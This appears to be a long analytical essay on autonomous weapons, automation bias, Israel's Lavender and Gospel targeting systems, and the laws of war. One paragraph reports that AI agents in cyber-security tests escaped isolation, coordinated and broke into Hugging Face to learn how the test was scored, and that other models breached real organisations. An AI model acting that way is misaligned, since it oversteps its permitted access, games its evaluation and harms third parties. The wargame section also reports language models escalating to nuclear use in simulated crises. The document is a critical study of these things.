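*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs the crash from trading records and quotes the official account by two US regulators. At 2.32 p.m., a large fund began to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This works well enough if high volume means that many people want to buy, but high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. According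 to the official report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded over 27,000 contracts within seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

If traders raise the volume from 10,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute by reselling the same contracts to each other, the fund's program sells 4,500 in the next minute instead of 900, although no new buyers have appeared. The price of the contracts fell by 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes before the exchange's software stopped trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and rose by 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2.51. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse, and recommend short trading pauses of this kind.

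In a military version, two armies on either side of a border might have systems that return fire automatically. Suppose one side's system fires *a* shots for every incoming shot it detects, and the other side's fires *b*. Each full exchange then multiplies the amount of fire by *a* × *b*. If both numbers are 1.2, the product is 1.44, and ten shots fired at a flock of birds would grow to about 380 after ten exchanges. If both are 0.8, the product is 0.64, and the firing dies out after about six exchanges.

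Restraint on one side may not be enough. If one army chooses 0.8 but the other has secretly chosen 1.5, the product is 1.2 and the fighting still grows. The first army can't discover this by testing its own system, because the result also depends on a number that only the enemy knows. It could limit the total number of shots its system may fire before an officer has to reset it, but the system would then also stop after that many shots in a real attack.

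Trading halts are hard to copy in war. Paul Scharre, an American researcher on autonomous weapons, warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent of the market's circuit breakers and that a "flash war" would be disastrous. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests similar automatic halts for military AI. But no authority can pause two armies at once, as an exchange can pause all its traders, and a side that pauses alone may be hit. Defense One (2015) proposed using a person as a "human circuit breaker", on the model of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who distrusted a false missile warning in 1983 and didn't report it to his superiors as an attack. A person can do this only if events move slowly enough.

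People would often have time to intervene with drones. A drone may need ten minutes to reach its target and can explode only once, while trading programs can react thousands of times a minute and keep going all day. Missile defences and electronic jammers react much faster than drones, so they seem more likely to get caught in a rapid exchange. None of these writers describes a case in which opposing autonomous weapons escalated a conflict by themselves. The trading crash is evidence that simple automated rules can interact badly, but it doesn't show how likely this is in a war. Damage in a war would also be harder to undo than the crash, after which the exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades.

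### Language models in wargames and security tests

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) also studied escalation, by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises between two fictional powers. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

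At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. The models sometimes reduced their level of violence but never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline but used them in every game with a deadline.

The game also included random accidents that replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. The game told only that model about the accident. Accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's already extreme choices into all-out nuclear war. This resembles the border example, in which one side treats the other's mistake as an attack. But Payne built that confusion into the rules by showing the opponent the resulting action and not the intended one.

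The figure of 95 per cent is less surprising given how many decisions each game involved. The average game had about 16 turns, with two players deciding in each. If every decision had an independent 10 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, about 96 per cent of games would include it at least once. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested single decisions instead. In its escalation scenarios, each model chose a nuclear threat or attack in between 8 and 23 per cent of its answers.

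Jensen and colleagues also found the answers unstable. They put every question to each of eight models five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment that presented the same crisis in different languages. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several of the nine models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all of them took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. They may behave differently when advising a real government.

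These studies are weak evidence about drones because the models in them act as advisers, reading a description of a crisis and writing out an argument. The image program in the farmland drone has no concept of credibility or a deadline, and can't decide to bluff. The wargames are more relevant to planning software that may one day use language models to propose responses to an attack. But Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial, with fictional states and rules for winning that real leaders don't have.

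Language models that could reach other computers during security tests have gone beyond what their developers permitted. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The testing organisation METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three real organisations because the tests were badly configured. No weapon was involved in these cases, and the software in a small attack drone can't write programs or break into a server.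 But an army that gives AI agents like these access to its weapons network would have to make sure that the limits on them work, which OpenAI and Anthropic failed to do in their own tests.

### Recall, shared warnings and repairs

A connection can also save lives. A better connection might have given the Patriot crew in 2003 the full picture of the airspace and saved the two men in the British Tornado. Delta helps Ukrainian units tell friendly drones from hostile ones, according to CSIS. If a crew saw a family return to a farmhouse, it could mark the building as protected for every connected drone in the area within seconds. A drone without a radio would keep using the map it had at launch.

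Whether recall is worth the danger of takeover depends on how likely each is. Suppose 1,000 drones select the wrong target 10 times. The link works in 60 per cent of those cases, and the operator notices half of the mistakes he could stop, so recall prevents 3 wrongful attacks. Suppose the link also creates a probability q that an enemy takes over the whole fleet and causes 1,000 wrongful attacks. The link reduces the expected number only if

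1,000 × q < 3

so q must be below 3 in 1,000. Nobody knows q for a real fleet. The calculation does suggest that an army should worry less about the takeover of a single drone than about a flaw that gives access to all of them.

Designers can improve this balance by restricting what the link can do. The drone could accept lists of protected places and orders to stop, but ignore any message that adds a target or enlarges its search area. An enemy who imitated the operator could then make it hold fire but not redirect it. That would be a military loss, but the farmers would be safe. But the restriction has to survive an attack on the drone's main software. Flaws like those in the Unitree robots give an attacker complete control, so the limits would have to sit on a separate chip that no radio message can change.

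Connection also makes repairs faster. If technicians need ten minutes to update each drone by cable, updating 1,000 drones takes about 167 hours, while a network could deliver the same update overnight. A fault on a company's own servers is even quicker to fix. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree stopped strangers from reaching other people's robots in July 2026 by changing one check on its cloud service. But when a researcher published the remaining flaws in late August, nobody had confirmed a version of the robot's own software that fixed them.

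A network can deliver a faulty update as quickly as a fix. An army with 1,000 drones could install each update on 50 of them first and wait a few days before sending it to the rest. A new fault found during the wait would affect at most 50 drones, but the other 950 would keep flying with any fault the update was meant to fix.

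## Can human operators catch a weapon's mistakes in time?

The estimate that recalling drones might prevent 3 of 10 wrongful attacks assumes that operators notice half of the mistakes they could stop. The real share could be much higher or lower, depending on what the operators know, how long they have to decide, and how readily they trust the machine.

### Three forms of supervision

A person can approve each attack ("in the loop"), watch a weapon that attacks by itself and stop it if something looks wrong ("on the loop"), or only set limits before launch.

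To approve an attack properly, an operator needs to know what the object is, who is near it and whether anything has changed since the last look. Video often can't show all of this, so the operator may need other intelligence, which takes minutes or hours to check. Approvals also go out of date. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, describes an Israeli air strike in November 2023 on a money changer linked to the militant group Islamic Jihad. Intelligence officers had last checked his location seven hours before the strike. He was no longer there, and the strike killed two women.

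Watching attacks with a stop button takes the operator less work per attack than approving each one, but leaves much less time. If the farmland drone picks a vehicle 500 metres away, the operator has 20 seconds to see what it has chosen, judge that the choice is wrong and press the button. If this takes 10 seconds per drone and ten drones dive together, the operator can check only two of them. An overloaded operator who has to approve attacks delays them, but one who can only stop them lets some through unchecked, as could happen with Patriot crews in automatic mode.

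Setting limits beforehand gives the officer plenty of time, but he has to predict everything the drone might meet and how it would respond.

| Form of supervision | What the person must know | Time available | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each attack | What this object is and who is near it now | Minutes to hours, if the target stays put | The drone holds fire, or continues to a target already approved |
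| Watching, with a stop button | What each drone has just chosen and whether that is a mistake | Often seconds | Nobody can stop the attack, unless the drone is built to break it off |
| Setting limits beforehand | What could enter the area and how the drone would react | Hours or days before launch | The limits still apply, but nobody can change them |

An army can combine all three, but only the limits are sure to survive jamming.

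### Sixty proposals an hour

Suppose targeting software proposes 60 targets an hour, and a proper check of each takes three minutes. The checking then takes

60 × 3 = 180 minutes

in every hour, which is work for three people who never rest. If each of them takes a 15-minute break every hour, the job needs four people, or twelve to cover a whole day in eight-hour shifts.

An operator working alone who receives 60 target proposals an hour has one minute to check each. If he takes three minutes, he checks 20 an hour and falls 40 behind. At the end of an eight-hour shift, 320 proposals are waiting. Checking them would take another 16 hours, and many of the targets will have moved.

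The number of mistakes that get through depends on how he handles the backlog. Suppose 6 of the 60 proposals are wrong, and a three-minute check catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones. Three people checking all 60 would let through 1.2 mistakes an hour on average. One person who checks 20 and approves the other 40 unchecked would let through 4.4. If he let those 40 lapse instead, he would approve only 0.4 mistakes an hour, fewer than the team of three. But the army would lose about 36 good targets an hour, which a commander in the middle of a battle may not accept.

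Armies often buy this kind of software to save staff. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to find targets in images and other data. Using Maven, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the Iraq war. If both teams handled the same number of targets, each person in the newer one handled more than 100 times as many. That may be harmless if the software replaced people who copied coordinates from one map to another, but not if it replaced people who checked the intelligence. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

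### Automation bias

Even an operator with enough time may still miss a mistake because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal despite contrary evidence. This bias can lead to two kinds of error. The main danger for people who approve attacks is an error of commission, in which they follow bad advice, while people who only monitor the weapon are more prone to an error of omission, in which they do nothing because the machine raised no alarm.

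The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example, stating that the Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner. The official investigation supports only the weaker claim that Aegis had the aircraft's correct altitude and the crew believed a wrong one.

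Automation bias can get worse as machines improve. In a research review that Kahn and colleagues quote, people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This may be because operators have less reason to stay alert when mistakes are rare. An operator who reviews 60 proposals an hour gets six bad ones if 10 per cent are wrong. If 0.1 per cent are wrong, he gets one about every 17 hours, so he may work two shifts in which every doubt he has proves unfounded.

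In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, responded to advice. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from an adviser described as either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. The researchers also described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

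Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI by combining their knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The share peaked at 25 per cent among people with a low to middling background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know almost nothing about AI are slightly averse to it, while people who know a little trust it too much. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding.

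The curve alone doesn't establish that. Changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, and the people with the most background changed theirs even less often than the supposedly averse beginners. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so there were also few real experts. Better evidence for the conclusion comes from the people who had done badly in practice. Among them, nearly 70 per cent of the changes made by those with the most AI background were corrections, compared with about half for those with the least.

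Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice themselves, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. Counting only the trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated rates of about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group.

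Kahn and colleagues classify roughly 45 per cent of trials in both groups as algorithm aversion, meaning that cadets failed to follow correct AI advice. This figure is probably far too high, because the analysis seems to include cadets whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice in total, and the analysis includes 516.

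The cadets' advantage is also hard to explain. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But practice scores did not predict automation bias in the researchers' statistical model. The two surveys were three years apart, and cadets are not experienced officers. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, so it didn't measure how well an operator would monitor a drone and stop it when necessary.

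### Lavender and The Gospel

The most detailed accounts of people approving a machine's proposals in war concern two Israeli systems used in Gaza. Both are decision-support systems, so their record is evidence about the weakness of human approval, not about weapons that attack by themselves.

The Gospel, an Israeli AI system, searches intercepted messages, satellite images and other data for military sites such as tunnels and rockets. According to a Washington Post investigation from late 2024, Israel's former chief of staff Aviv Kohavi said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while the system generated 100 a day. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by December 2023, and that its military claimed The Gospel helped to find enemies quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

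Three people familiar with Lavender told The Washington Post that it scores how likely someone is to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Frequently changing address or phone number could raise the score, as could being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Families who have fled their homes in a war may do all of these things.

Lavender became widely known through Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an article in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that drew on six intelligence officers. According to Democracy Now!, they said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. By their account, as relayed by Ynetnews, the army approved its extensive use after an intelligence unit checked a random sample and concluded that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate. In the extract published by Longreads (2024), one source said that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make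 sure it was a man. Another officer, quoted in a Guardian report republished by Ednews, checked dozens of targets a day and felt he had "zero added-value as a human".

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were errors, it wrongly marked 3,700. Checking a target's sex would have caught few of these errors. If 100 of 1,000 marked people are not militants, and 10 of those 100 are women, the check removes the 10 women and leaves 90 men whom nobody has any further reason to question. The 10 per cent error rate is uncertain because it depends on how well the people who checked the sample knew who belonged to Hamas.

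The IDF, Israel's military, denied much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The statement doesn't give the time analysts actually spent doing so. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) points out that the military doesn't appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

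Later reporting confirmed parts of both accounts. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. Sixteen of them described databases, including Lavender, that listed suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which is closer to the military's description of Lavender than to that of a scoring system. But three officers said that in some units, being listed in Lavender was enough to confirm someone as a militant. The military told the Times that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. At least eight officers said that checks varied between units, and that some units accepted a person as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing.

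The Washington Post found that vetting a target took between three minutes and five hours. Its sources said the military had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any confirmation. Another source said at times the only check was whether the target was male.

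In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation to support their view that early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. The longer review times suggest that 20 seconds was not the general rule. But the Post's sources also described cases with almost no checking, so the investigation doesn't refute the officers who spoke to +972. Most likely, some units checked carefully and others hardly at all. Nobody outside the military can say how many strikes received each kind of review, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that the claims can't be fully verified unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

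The workload made thorough checks difficult. The historian Adam Raz calculated for the Post that Israel hit about two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. Checking targets at that rate would take six people if each check lasted three minutes, but 600 if each lasted five hours. The targeting centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock. Analysts had vetted many of the earliest targets before the war, so the burden was smaller at first. According to Kingsley, the air force used up much of that list within days, and five officers said that many officers were then encouraged to propose a certain number of new targets each day.

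Better checking would not have prevented all the civilian deaths, because commanders had knowingly accepted many of them. On 7 October 2023, the military allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, even one on a low-ranking fighter. Three days later it killed its intended target, Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad, in a strike that also killed 20 members of his extended family, according to his brother.

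### Training, displays and limits on pace

Training probably helps. The West Point cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for advisers described as extensively tested as for those still in testing, while young people from the general public hardly distinguished between the two. But the study can't show that training caused this, since people who choose a military academy may already differ from others. Background in AI did not predict automation bias in the statistical model. Training also doesn't give an analyst who has only 20 seconds any more time.

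Displays could show how uncertain the software is, but Larwood and colleagues note that AI systems routinely lack the methods needed to do this. An uncertainty estimate is also useful only if it is accurate, and image programs can report high confidence even under heavy cloud. Showing the operator where a proposal came from and how old the information is may be more helpful. In Israel, according to the Post, an analyst could open the data behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders didn't indicate whether an algorithm or a person had produced it.

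More explanation isn't always better. Larwood and colleagues, using an invented air traffic control system as their example, warn that if a recommendation takes too long to understand, controllers might ignore the system or follow it without understanding it. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found the most effective designs get people to verify the machine's answer independently. One way is to hide the machine's answer until the operator has recorded his own. Participants in both aircraft experiments gave their own answers first, so the results may understate the bias of an analyst who starts with a name the software has already marked.

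Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. If 10 per cent of proposals are wrong, the chance that 60 in a row are correct is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2 per cent, so an analyst who approves 60 in a row has almost certainly missed an error. Supervisors could also insert a few proposals that they know to be false, as airports do when they add images of fictional weapons to baggage scans, but the system would have to block any attack based on the false proposals.

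None of these measures creates more time, so an army may also have to limit the rate of attacks:

highest rate per hour = (reviewers × working minutes per hour) / minutes per check

Three reviewers who each work 45 minutes an hour and take three minutes per check could handle 45 proposals an hour. The software could hold back the rest until a reviewer is free. Commanders could get around this limit by cutting the time per check to one minute, which would triple the permitted rate without adding reviewers.

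Kingsley reports that on 8 October 2023, Israel's high command set a related limit, allowing strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials described this as a precaution to cap the number of daily strikes, but a scholar at West Point warned that officers might mistake it for a quota. The military removed the limit two days later.

A limit on pace also makes little sense for a ship's gun, because its crew has to do most of the checking before switching it to automatic. They have to make sure that no friendly or civilian aircraft is likely to come within range.

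## Is existing law enough, or are new limits needed?

Suppose the farmland drone, flying with its radio off, classifies a new model of potato harvester as an "armoured vehicle" with a score of 0.95 and kills the farmer driving it. The drone intended nothing, and punishing it would be pointless. The farmer's family would still want to know who was to blame and whether the law should have let anyone launch the drone.

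### Blame for a mistaken strike

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that there might be nobody to fairly blame when an autonomous weapon kills people it shouldn't. He imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the buyers that this could happen, and if the machine learns from experience, they can neither predict nor control what it does. The officer who sent it did not control its choice either, so blaming the officer would be unfair. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who is independent enough that adults don't fully control him but too immature to bear the blame himself. He thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and that having nobody to blame is unfair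 to the dead, so he concludes that using such a machine is wrong.

Sparrow's argument is about a machine with something like its own beliefs and desires. The farmland drone has neither. He agrees that existing autonomous weapons are more like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But a weaker version of his argument applies to the drone, because the officer may not be able to foresee which harmless objects a learned classifier will mistake for a tank. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, also finds the worry about a gap in liability most convincing when a machine behaves unpredictably.

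In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) reply to Sparrow with his own comparison to child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. Kony is responsible for the killings those children carried out because he armed them and led them into it. Giving a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it is negligence, and Simpson and Müller think the same is true of giving it to a machine that isn't competent. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke also rejects Sparrow's conclusion and looks for the responsible people throughout the military chain of command.

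Existing law assigns responsibility in several ways. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable for his subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A drone can't commit a crime, so the doctrine would mainly affect a colonel who let his officers launch drones recklessly. An officer who launched a drone would answer for his own decision. Under the law of state responsibility, a state whose forces launched an unlawful drone strike owes reparation even if no individual is guilty.

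States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, must also review new weapons before using them to determine whether they would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ICRC says states must repeat the review after any modification that changes a weapon's function or effects. New weights for the drone's classifier would require another review if they changed what it selects. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

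Who is to blame for the farmer's death depends on what people knew and did before the launch.

| Before the strike | Who is most plausibly to blame |
|---|---|
| Tests showed that the program confuses harvesters with armoured vehicles, and the officer launched the drone at harvest time anyway | The officer |
| The manufacturer hid those tests | The manufacturer's managers |
| The reviewers approved the drone without any trials on farmland in autumn | The reviewers, and whoever set their standards |
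| Everyone tested carefully, but this harvester came onto the market last month | Possibly nobody |

Even the officer in the first case might not be a war criminal. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so carelessness is usually not enough. Lawyers also disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the law at all. If it doesn't, the state in the last case owes the family nothing, though it could choose to pay.

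Simpson and Müller accept that cases like the last one will happen, and compare them to a bridge that collapses after rain expected once in 300 years. The engineers could have built a stronger bridge, but the money was better spent elsewhere, so the deaths are nobody's fault. With some products, a single case doesn't show whether something went wrong. If it is acceptable for 1 in 1,000 patients to hallucinate after taking a malaria drug, one patient's hallucinations are no evidence that the drug is worse than it should be. Simpson and Müller still hold the company responsible, because it knowingly sells something that can cause serious harm, but a company can be responsible in this sense without being to blame.

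A government might likewise accept one wrongful strike per 1,000 attacks. If its drones stayed within that limit, the government would be responsible for the farmer's death, but no individual would be to blame. But while people take malaria drugs for their own protection, the farmer may get no benefit from the drone. Simpson and Müller therefore think that the crucial question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, and that governments have a duty to regulate it.

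Sparrow also accepts that accidents happen in war. He objects to weapons that by their nature make it *typically* impossible to find a responsible person. That objection may not apply to the farmland drone, since somebody was careless in three of the four cases. Deaths are also sometimes nobody's fault when people operate the weapons. US Central Command, for example, found no negligence after a Patriot crew killed two British airmen in 2003.

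Investigators can't tell the four cases apart without test reports and flight records. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), says it is undisputed that people must remain responsible, but that the policy debate has paid little attention to how to hold them responsible in practice. The researchers later wrote in a 2023 post on the ICRC's blog that violations will stay hard to identify until it is clearer what the law permits, requires and prohibits. Reed's *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* argues for a new mechanism to assign accountability.

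### Dignity, mercy and fear

Some critics would object even if the drone had lawfully hit an enemy soldier. Sparrow writes that the least we owe our enemies is for someone to accept responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that otherwise we treat them like vermin. A sniper has to consider one particular person, at least for a moment, but the officer who launches the drone has chosen only a category of target and an area, so nobody considers the soldier who dies as an individual. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots also appealed to human dignity in a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2026).

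Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make a related objection, that a machine can't act for the right reasons and that nobody can turn moral reasoning into code. The 2017 article *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* disputes this argument and Sparrow's, and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. A shorter version, the Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us".

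This seems right about the farmland drone. It has no reasons of its own, so we should judge the reasons of the people who built and launched it. But those people still never considered the soldier as an individual. This is a difficult case for the dignity argument because artillery crews who shell a trench over the horizon don't either, and few people think that all artillery is an affront to dignity. In a later article, *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow concedes that the theoretical case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, though he thinks it is strong enough to support a ban.

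The argument from mercy concerns people whom the law allows a soldier to kill but whom the soldier might spare. George Orwell described seeing an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War run along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell didn't shoot, partly because of the trousers. A drone programmed to attack soldiers would have attacked him. Its engineers could hardly prevent such attacks by writing a rule for each case, because the next soldier whom someone might spare will be doing something different.

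The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that a machine's lack of feeling could make it behave more ethically than soldiers. In an IEEE Spectrum article, he lists possible reasons why soldiers commit war crimes, including a desire for revenge after heavy losses, weak leadership when commanders keep changing, and insulting names that dehumanise the enemy. A drone has none of these motives. It can also wait longer before firing, because nobody on board will die if the person in front of it turns out to be hostile. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that robots that behaved more ethically than soldiers would reduce civilian casualties even if they were imperfect. He points out elsewhere that soldiers set a low bar because they have so often slaughtered civilians.

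The Vincennes disaster supports part of this, since stress probably contributed to the crew's mistaken reports about the airliner. But the drone killed the farmer because it misclassified his harvester, not out of anger. Drones also can't refuse an order. A government that wants to massacre a village needs soldiers willing to do it, and some may refuse or talk about it afterwards, whereas drones would attack anyone who matched the profile.

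Arkin proposes programming the weapons to follow the law. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) quotes a technical report on such a design, which describes its first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision". Even a finished version would restrain only governments that chose to install it.

To support his claim, Arkin would need to compare how often soldiers and machines wrongly attack people in the same situations. The comparison should count every encounter with a protected person, including those in which nobody fired. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack in 1 of every 500 such encounters. By the 3/n rule for tests with no failures, a drone would need about 1,500 independent encounters without a wrongful attack to show with 95 per cent confidence that it does better. The encounters would have to include wounded soldiers, unusual ways of surrendering, and enemies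 who try to deceive the drone.

It is hard to establish how often soldiers injure or kill innocent people, because armies depend on soldiers to report each other. *Warfare* cites research finding that up to 45 per cent of US soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines would not report a comrade for doing so, though it doesn't identify the survey. If these figures are even roughly right, official records undercount such cases, and a comparison based on them would unfairly favour soldiers over autonomous weapons.

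The comparison also depends on which soldier the drone would replace. An autonomous drone may do better than a frightened infantryman in a doorway, but an army that already has drones could instead have an operator watch the video from a safe room and make the decision. Because the operator has much less to fear, replacing him would do less to keep fear out of the decision, and his judgement would still be lost. Arkin's claim is plausible for some situations, but none of these works makes the comparison needed to support it.

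### What the law already forbids

People who think existing law is enough can point to how much it already forbids. IHL applies to new technology even when it doesn't mention it. It prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users can't direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. It also prohibits using an otherwise lawful weapon indiscriminately. The ICRC gives the example of an officer who activates an autonomous weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it. An officer who launched the farmland drone at harvest time without finding out how it classifies harvesters would therefore have broken existing law.

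An army also cannot excuse civilian deaths by saying that the weapon acted too fast for anyone to stop it. If the army could feasibly have used a slower weapon that left time to intervene, the rules on precautions may have required it to do so. A new treaty might add little, and a badly drafted one could ban useful weapons such as ships' defensive guns. *Warfare* also expresses doubt that anyone can write lasting rules for a technology that may look very different in five years.

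The ICRC accepts much of this argument. It says rigorous weapon reviews should already lead to many of the limits it wants. But states disagree about what the existing rules require, and each state reviews its own weapons. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that restricts autonomous weapons in general and bans two kinds.

One proposed ban would cover weapons whose effects the user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC argues that using such a weapon amounts to firing blind. It gives machine learning and certain swarms as likely examples, and is especially concerned about weapons that change their behaviour after activation. It says a commander using a complex swarm would have only probabilities to rely on.

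That can't be the whole test, because artillery shells also scatter according to probabilities, and gunners can use them lawfully because they have measured the scatter. The farmland drone's weights are frozen, so engineers can measure its errors too, but nobody can fully explain why one harvester scored 0.95. If "explain" means accounting for each score, the treaty would ban the drone and most other weapons that rely on a large neural network. If thorough testing is enough, the drone would be legal wherever conditions resemble the tests. The ICRC asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects, so states would probably keep arguing about how much testing is enough.

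The other ban would cover weapons that target people. It is easier to apply, because a weapon's target profile either represents people or doesn't. The wording the ICRC proposed in August 2026 covers any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC gives two reasons for this ban besides the difficulty of recognising surrender. In war, a large swarm that couldn't recognise surrender or wounds might leave no survivors, which could violate the rule against denying quarter. Police might also adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows officers to use force only when absolutely necessary.

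An opponent could reply that this ban would forbid some lawful attacks, such as those on soldiers in a trench many kilometres from any civilian. Oddly, it would also allow a drone to attack a tank and kill the crew inside, but not to attack the same crew on foot. The landmine treaty makes a similar distinction, banning mines designed for people but allowing mines designed for vehicles. The distinction makes sense because few civilians drive anything that looks like a tank, while every civilian on foot looks somewhat like a soldier.

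The remaining disagreement is whether to give up some lawful attacks in order to prevent unlawful ones. The ICRC notes that states have accepted this trade before by restricting weapons that the general rules didn't forbid in every situation. The draft that states discussed in August 2026 prohibited weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, but didn't prohibit weapons that target people. The ICRC called for both bans again in November, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

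### Verification and the cost of restraint

A ban on possessing autonomous drones would be almost impossible to verify by inspection, because piloted drones can carry the same cameras, chips and radios. Inspectors could ask to examine the software, but an army with a fast network could replace it on 1,000 drones the following night.

A ban on using autonomous weapons would be easier to check, at least after a suspicious strike. A treaty could require every armed drone to keep a tamper-resistant record of each attack. The attacker could refuse to hand over the record, but this would look suspicious if other states routinely released theirs. Preparing to break a ban on targeting people might also leave evidence before any attack, such as thousands of labelled images of soldiers and trials against human-shaped dummies. But software that only points out soldiers to a drone pilot would need the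 same images, so finding them would be weak evidence of a violation.

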